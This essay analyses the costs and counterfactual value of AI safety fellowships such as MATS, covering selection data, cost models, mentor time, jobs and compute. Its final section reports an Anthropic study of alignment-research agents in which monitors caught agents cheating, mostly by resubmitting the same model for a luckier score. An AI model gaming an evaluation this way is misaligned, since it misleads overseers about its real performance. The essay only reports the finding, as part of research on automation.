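#### What MATS could do with its applications

MATS has much of the data for a comparison like this. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short. On the empirical track, a model then graded the rest, with research skills worth 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people reached a final stage, in which mentors ranked the applicants to their own projects, and MATS made about 120 offers.

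Comparing applicants just above and just below the final stage's cutoff probably wouldn't work, even though the cutoff uses a numerical score, which normally suits this kind of comparison. Passing it only allowed mentors to consider an applicant. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who passed it in the normal way on the empirical track, so applicants just above the cutoff didn't get a place at MATS either.

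MATS also made exceptions. It let through 14 people training with Neel Nanda who had failed the second stage, and mentors ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's separate process. It added another 118 people to the final stage, and mentors ranked 11% of those. The NIH made exceptions too, and about one in eight fellowship applications received a decision that didn't match its score. An earlier threshold study estimated that the fellowships increased publications by 20%, but Heggeness and colleagues argue that so many exceptions make the method invalid for these fellowships. Wang and colleagues dealt with exceptions to the R01 cutoff by comparing applicants according to which side of it they scored on, whether or not they got the money.

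A more promising approach is for MATS to compare the last people to receive offers from each group of mentors with the first people on that group's waiting list. There is some reason to think these applicants have similar ability. In the final stage of the empirical track, an applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher application score than one they didn't rank only about 68% of the time. Among 87 applicants who took a work test, application scores had almost no correlation with test results (0.05), though MATS warns that these applicants were already heavily selected.

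One cohort would be too small for a precise answer. Suppose MATS compared 60 people just above the admissions cutoff with 60 just below it, and found that 70% and 50%, respectively, were doing alignment research two years later. The 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so the share of researchers in the admitted group who would not otherwise be doing this work could be anywhere from about 4% to 53%. With three such cohorts, the margin would fall to about 10 points and the range would narrow to roughly 14% to 43%.

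Some applicants who narrowly miss one MATS cohort will join a later one, and others will go to LASR, Pivotal or Anthropic. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, or 26%, had applied before. Comparing admitted applicants with those who narrowly missed a place would therefore measure the effect of getting into MATS this time, which is useful to a funder considering a few extra places, but it would understate the effect of MATS compared with no fellowship.

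Competition for jobs creates the opposite error. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for 120 jobs. Without MATS, 60 people from each group would get one. With MATS, 70 fellows and 50 near misses do. The study would find a 20-point effect even though the field had gained nobody. This is plausible because alumni in the 2025 survey credited MATS with a stronger résumé almost as often as with better skills, and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. A résumé or reference mainly moves someone up an employer's list, although it may also help the employer choose well.

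A lottery among applicants near the admission cutoff would give cleaner evidence than comparing applicants with similar rankings. But mentors choose their own fellows at MATS, and some might refuse to take one picked at random. A study of earlier cohorts wouldn't require the mentors' cooperation. MATS would need its old rankings, permission to use them for research, and a search of public profiles like the one Clay did for 647 fellows.

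### A $35 research year

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 model shows how far a result can depend on assumptions. The Center for AI Safety calculates the expected quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) from each participant as

$$w \times g \times \int_0^{60} L(t)\,R(t)\,P(t)\,D(t)\,Q(t)\,dt$$

where *w* is a weight for the person's role, *g* is their ability, and *t* is years from the start of the program. *L* is the amount of time they spend on research, *R* the relevance of their topic, *P* their productivity compared with its peak, *D* the discount for later research and *Q* the chance that they are still in AI.

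| Program | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs added per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Baseline: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

At these rates, a research year costs about $35 at the social event and nearly $29,000 through a PhD.

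In both baselines, someone with ten times average ability is paid to work on trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model. The Center considers this topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness and assumes that the person would otherwise have done work irrelevant to safety. One year of a scientist's time is therefore worth 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs. Small deductions for productivity and timing reduce this to 84. A PhD student's work counts for a tenth as much, so five years of it would be worth 50 QARYs before adjustments. The total falls to 8.7 because students are less productive than they will be later in their careers and because the Center discounts work done in later years. In both cases, the Center assumes that the benefit ends when the funding ends.

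The social event scores about 74 times as high as the competition. Most of that comes from cost. The event cost about $15 per participant, compared with $300 for the competition, which alone puts it ahead by a factor of 19. Weighting participants by role raises that factor to 112, because the Center counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of one, and the event attracted more professors and the competition more engineers. Assumptions about what participants work on reduce the factor to 72, and the remaining adjustments hardly change it.

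A reader who examined the code questioned the Center's apparent assumption that attending the event raised the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257, or by 25%, which is worth about half a QARY per attendee. The reader found an increase that large surprising for one social event and asked whether the Center knew of a particularly valuable collaboration that had started there. The reader also suspected an error, since one part of the calculation used 400 attendees and another implied about 312, but wasn't confident of having understood the code.

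The ranking is less sensitive to the assumed 25% than the estimate is. If everything else stays the same, the event remains ahead of the competition until that figure falls to about 0.3%. But the Center says socials scale much less well than competitions, so a lead in this table doesn't mean a funder should spend $1 million on socials, which would pay for about 190 of them.

The Center also doesn't conclude that competitions are a waste of money. A hypothetical competition with a smaller prize fund, on a topic the Center considers 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, scores 9,900 QARYs per $1 million instead of 390. Nearly all of that improvement comes from an opinion about which research matters. The Center acknowledges that two plausible opinions could change the estimate of a program's benefit by a factor of more than 1,000. It estimated relevance by asking people who ran the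 programs, which it calls "not a robust method". It recommends comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of a control group.

The discount for later research matters most when comparing programs for students with programs for professionals. The Center for AI Safety discounts later research by 20% a year, so it would exchange one research year today for six research years eight years from now, about when a student now entering the third year of college would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks that research becomes 20% more valuable each year would accept 0.23 of a research year at that later date instead, and so would value the same student's future work about 26 times as highly as the Center does.

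The model does have the advantage that critics can find and dispute the 25% figure, which is much harder when a program reports only that its alumni are doing well.

### When a few alumni account for most of the value

Counting additional researchers gives each one equal weight, but a program's value may come mostly from a few people. Suppose that 97 of 100 fellows each do one unit of useful work and the other three found organizations like Apollo Research, worth 100 units each. The average is about four units per fellow, although no fellow produces that amount. At MATS's average of $59,000 per fellow, a unit costs about $15,000. If the three founders had been ordinary fellows, a unit would have cost $59,000.

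The additional share then depends on whose career the program changed. Assume that half of the ordinary fellows would have entered the field anyway.

| Chance that each founder's organization needed the program | Additional share of people | Additional share of value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 20% |
| 90% | 51% | 80% |

The program added four times as much value in one of these cases as in the other, but the two would be hard to tell apart with a survey of the whole cohort.

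Marius Hobbhahn is confident that Apollo needed MATS, though he had prepared for years and already had a grant for safety research before he attended. Someone so committed would probably have stayed in the field without MATS. But starting an organization also depends on finding a neglected problem and the right colleagues at the right time, and a fellowship can help with that even if the person needs little training.

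Luck also makes cohorts hard to compare. If each fellow has a 1% chance of founding such an organization, 37% of cohorts of 100 will contain no founder. A funder who judged the program by one of those cohorts would greatly underestimate its value.

Comparing applicants who just missed admission with those who just got in can't settle whether the founders needed the program, because it covers only people near the admission cutoff. The comparison is useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places, since those places would go to similar people. A funder deciding whether MATS should exist at all has to judge how much a handful of unusual careers depended on it. Detailed interviews with the founders and the people who worked with them at the time may be more useful for that decision than a larger survey.

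## Does each further researcher cost more as programs grow?

An additional participant usually costs a program less than its average participant, because the program already has staff and offices. But an additional productive researcher may still cost much more than average. Fellowships have found plenty of applicants and mentors so far, but jobs for the people they train look scarcer.

A past average can hide this. Suppose a fellowship with MATS's costs and 80% placement rate grows from 200 places a year to 240. The first 200 places cost $59,000 each on average, and the 40 new ones cost $40,800 each. The cost of each further placement then depends on how the larger cohort does in the job market:

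| Placement rate after the expansion | People placed | Average cost per placement | Cost of each further placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as before | 192 | $70,000 | $51,000 |
| 75% | 180 | $75,000 | $82,000 |
| 70% | 168 | $80,000 | $204,000 |

In the last row, the expansion placed just eight more people for $1.6 million, or $200,000 each. The average cost per person placed rose only 8% from $74,000, which a funder could easily attribute to inflation.

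### Good applicants

MATS has no shortage of applicants. It accepted 69 of 461 applicants (15%) for its summer 2023 program, according to the program's report by Rocket, Gil and colleagues. For summer 2026, it drew about 2,200 applicants and made offers to about 5%.

These numbers are weak evidence of how good the last person admitted was. Even in 2023, MATS expected that some of its 60 scholars would never do enough useful alignment research to justify mentoring them, and one mentor rejected every applicant. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, Kairos and Constellation write that the returns from further researchers are already shrinking, especially outside the top 10%. If they are right, the next fellow will contribute less than the last one but cost as much to train.

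Pivotal, which grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, takes a more optimistic view. In a reply beneath its post *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, someone apparently on its staff guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed roughly constant for two years because places had grown along with interest. On this account, the best fellows have become more exceptional, while the last person admitted is about as good as before.

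That is plausible, but the writer called it a rough guess, and people running a growing program have an incentive to believe it. Testing it would require admission scores that are comparable across cohorts. MATS can't easily provide them because in 2026 it replaced separate applicant reviews by each group of mentors with a central review. The admission standard would fall if the number of places began to grow faster than interest in the program.

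#### The time of people who don't get in

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one unsuccessful applicant logged 22 hours applying to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on questions from particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Pivotal estimates that its application takes most people two to four hours. The MATS average is probably well below 22 hours, since people who fail the first stage don't take the later tests.

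The table gives the estimated cost of the time that about 2,080 people spent applying to MATS for summer 2026 without getting an offer. The hours per application are assumptions. The $50 hourly rate is about midway between the £20 and £60 that Pivotal uses in its examples.

| Assumed hours per application | Total hours | Value | Per fellow admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,240 | $312,000 | $2,600 |
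| 8 | 16,640 | $832,000 | $6,900 |
| 22 | 45,760 | $2,288,000 | $19,100 |

Whether another place adds to this cost depends on who applies for it. If acceptance rates stay constant, each new place attracts about 17 more unsuccessful applicants, who lose eight hours each, worth another $6,900 in total. If the new place goes to someone who would have applied anyway, nobody loses any extra time.

Applicants also save time by reusing their answers. The one who logged 22 hours recommends polishing the general MATS form, because other fellowships ask similar questions. One complaint in the discussion of *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* is that organizations looking for similar skills each run a full selection process. A shared first stage would save time for applicants and organizations.

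### Mentors' time

In 2023 MATS called mentors' time its main constraint, although a lack of money also limited the number of places that summer. There were 15 mentors for 60 scholars. Rocket and colleagues wrote that mentors often had only one to two hours a week to discuss the technical side of scholars' research. When MATS asked scholars whether their mentors would give them more time on request, 55% said probably or definitely not.

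MATS has since added mentors much faster than fellows. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in each cohort, while a February 2026 MATS job advert mentions more than 50 mentors for more than 100 fellows. By either count, each mentor now has one or two fellows on average, down from four. MATS accepted only 27% of the people who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 program, so it could apparently have taken on more. The newer mentors may be less experienced than the original 15, in which case the limit is now the quality of mentors rather than their number.

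MATS doesn't appear to have published a newer figure for weekly mentoring hours. Pivotal offers its 2026 fellows a weekly one-to-one meeting with their mentor, which suggests mentoring time hasn't changed much.

Suppose a mentor meets a fellow for an hour and a half a week over twelve weeks, and spends another 18 hours choosing the fellow and reading drafts, for a total of 36 hours. At $285,000 a year, the top of the MATS Residency's pay range, an hour costs about $140, so the mentor's time costs about $5,000.

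A mentor's employer presumably expects the mentor's research to be worth more than the salary. If so, when mentoring takes time from research, the field also loses the difference between the lost research's value and its cost.

| Value of an hour of the mentor's research | Pay for 36 hours | Further value lost | Total per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140, the same as pay | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
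| $420, three times pay | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| $1,000, ten times an average researcher's hour | $5,000 | $31,000 | $36,000 |

Including the middle row raises the cost of a further MATS fellow from $40,800 to $56,000, and of a further placement from $51,000 to $70,000. If all 2,000 fellows expected in 2026 took 36 hours of mentor time each, mentors would give up 36 working years. The cost per fellow should rise as programs grow, because the people who can most easily spare the time tend to volunteer first, and a mentor who takes a third fellow has less time left for their own best ideas.

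MATS claims the opposite, that supervising fellows also advances the mentor's own work. According to Rocket and colleagues, mentors gain research assistance and become better supervisors. Even a small gain can make up for the time spent supervising. A fellow who works 40 hours a week for twelve weeks puts in 480 hours, so the mentor breaks even if each of those hours is worth 7.5% of an hour of the mentor's own work.

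This is most likely when the fellow works on a question the mentor already wanted answered. In 2023, about a quarter of scholars chose from a list or were assigned a project, another quarter had complete control over their direction, and the rest fell in between. Ten of the 15 mentors that summer had also taught in the previous program. Their return suggests that taking part hadn't badly hurt their research, though some may have come back out of duty or to find people to hire.

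Programs can also pay other people to do part of a mentor's job. MATS employed five coaches in 2023 to help scholars plan projects and careers. Of the scholars who used them, 15% thought that, given more time, their mentor could have provided nearly all of the same value, half thought some of it, and 35% thought little or none. So coaches partly replace mentors for an ordinary salary, but they can't replace a mentor's judgment about which questions are worth asking.

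### Jobs after training

A field with perhaps 3,000 full-time people can't easily absorb 2,000 fellows a year. If 80% of them found safety jobs, they would fill 1,600 posts. If 10% of the existing workforce left that year, 300 posts would open up, and employers would have to create the other 1,300, expanding the field by 43%. If the field instead has about 1,000 people, as 80,000 Hours counted in 2025, it would have to more than double in a year.

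Fewer than 2,000 fellows need a job at any one time. SPAR accounts for a large part of the 2,000, and many of its participants are also studying for a degree. Other fellows attend two fellowships in the same year. But the number of openings also looks small. The eight safety organizations counted in June 2026 had 69 vacancies, only about four of them open to people early in their careers. If a post stays open for three months on average, which is a guess, those organizations fill about 280 posts a year, including 17 early-career ones. AI companies, universities and governments hire too, and some fellows get unadvertised jobs through their mentors.

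Kairos and Constellation report that a research vacancy at the organizations they know often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, compared with zero to five for other kinds of work. They had a reason to emphasize this difference, since they were announcing a program to train people for that other work, but the difference is consistent with the other evidence.

If jobs don't grow as fast as the number of fellows, placement rates can fall while the cost per participant stays the same. Suppose each fellow costs $59,000 to train, 1,000 fellows a year are looking for work, and employers have 800 posts for them, and then the number of fellows doubles to 2,000.

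| Fellows looking for work | Posts | Placement rate | Average cost per placement | Cost of each further placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | $74,000 | |
| 2,000, no new posts | 800 | 40% | $148,000 | no further placements |
| 2,000, alumni create 200 posts | 1,000 | 50% | $118,000 | $295,000 |

The middle row is too pessimistic, because employers with more candidates can make better hires and some alumni start organizations that employ others. The last row accounts for these founders, but an additional placement still costs four times the original average.

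This might not show up in a prestigious fellowship's results for years, because its follow-up surveys lag behind the job market and its fellows can get jobs that would otherwise go to alumni of other programs. MATS's 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole field has room for more people.

Donors could pay for more posts. At $200,000 each, 1,300 posts would cost $260 million a year, which is a lot but not out of proportion to the more than $1 billion Coefficient Giving is on track to commit in 2026. Supervision may be harder to buy. MATS concluded from its 2025 interviews that the shortage of senior researchers is keeping promising people out. A researcher who can supervise someone for an hour and a half a week over one summer may not be able to manage an employee all year.

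### Compute

A growing program can buy compute more easily than it can hire experienced supervisors. Fellowships buy a tiny share of the compute sold, so adding 40 fellows won't push up the price. The cost per fellow can still rise if the program relies on donated credits, because a company may donate enough for 100 fellows but not for 140, and the program would then pay full price for the rest.

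Larger compute allowances have made each technical fellow at MATS more expensive. But experiments may need more compute now, which would have raised the cost at a program of any size. Comparing this year's cost per fellow with last year's therefore doesn't show how growth affects cost.

Some research also needs things that programs can't buy. One of the six steps that MATS recommended after its interviews was to give people access to production codebases, the software that companies run. Only the companies can grant this access, and they may be willing to give it to a few dozen people but not to hundreds.

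### When new money raises pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when governments suddenly spend more on science, a significant part of the extra money goes into higher wages. This happens because most research spending is salaries and the number of scientists grows slowly. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well such spending works may be 30% to 50% too high. Higher wages also make research more expensive for companies that get no government money, so they do less of it.

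The argument rests on an identity in Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (2001). If *N* researchers each earn *w*, total spending is *E* = *N* × *w*. When *N* is fixed, any increase in *E* must raise *w*. During the US defense build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% relative to the economy. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that the build-up raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%.

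In practice the number of researchers does respond to pay, at least a little. Let *ε* be the percentage by which it grows when pay rises by 1%. If everyone earns the same, the cost of adding one more researcher is

$$\frac{dE}{dN} = w\left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The first part is the newcomer's own salary, and the second is the raise that everyone else gets. At a salary of $200,000:

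| Supply response *ε* | Yearly cost of one more researcher | Share of new money that adds people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $600,000 | 33% |
| 1 | $400,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $300,000 | 67% |
| 10 | $220,000 | 91% |

No one seems to have estimated *ε* for alignment research. It is probably low for senior researchers, who take years to develop. It should be higher for juniors, because alignment is small compared with machine learning, and a machine learning engineer can switch fields much faster than an undergraduate can become a physicist. Romer's figures on doctorates show how much the source of recruits matters. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US citizens earning PhDs in the natural sciences and engineering grew from about 8,000 a year to 10,000, while the number of noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

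Romer concluded that governments should pay to train more scientists instead of only subsidizing the companies that hire them. On that reasoning, fellowships are a better use of money than higher salaries. But he also noted that as the number of new PhDs grew in the 1990s, their job prospects generally got worse. Students had little warning of this. When Romer's research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programs in science and engineering for information, none sent figures on what their graduates earned.

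Romer considered the defense that research subsidies can buy more equipment even if they can't buy more scientists. He gave it little weight because equipment made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending. The defense is much stronger for alignment. If a technical fellow at MATS uses the full compute allowance in winter 2027, compute will account for 71% of the combined cost of compute and stipend. A funder who can't find another good researcher can still get more research by giving existing researchers more compute, or by paying for AI agents to use it.

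### Research by AI agents

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how far such agents can go. Teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix one fault in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score on public benchmarks. It repeated this for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method.

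After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The people submitted a single idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so part of it is luck. Stronger researchers with more time might have done better. Chen and colleagues first titled the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but in the revision they dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to failures that are already well characterized.

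Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the human researchers. The human rate is about 37 times higher, but the agents worked for longer. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, while one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. The agents' figure also excludes the processors that train the models and the work of building the benchmarks. The agents' main advantage in the study was that they tested what they proposed.

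If agents keep improving, a junior researcher could become less valuable. New researchers usually start by running experiments that someone else has specified, which is close to what the agents did. Human guidance also didn't help the agents much, since they did about as well in 30 runs that began from a person's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Kairos and Constellation also consider it plausible that safety research will be automated sooner than most other work.

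There are also good reasons to expect junior researchers to remain valuable. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an earlier study in which agents outperformed people on a different alignment problem. Yet *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by the same team (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), still describes human researchers as the bottleneck, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Agents also need checking. In the August study, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score. Many important questions in alignment have no benchmark, so somebody has to work out how to measure progress before an agent can start. Chen, the first author of the August study, did it as an Anthropic fellow, an example of a trainee doing work that agents can't yet do.

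If agents take over tasks that fill 70% of a new researcher's time, a researcher who can spend the freed time on the remaining tasks will do 3.3 times as much of them, and will lose no value if those tasks are equally valuable. A researcher who can't do more of them will lose 70% of their value. The training cost for a MATS fellow, which is $33,000 per productive year over five years, excluding salary, would then rise to $110,000 for the same amount of useful work.
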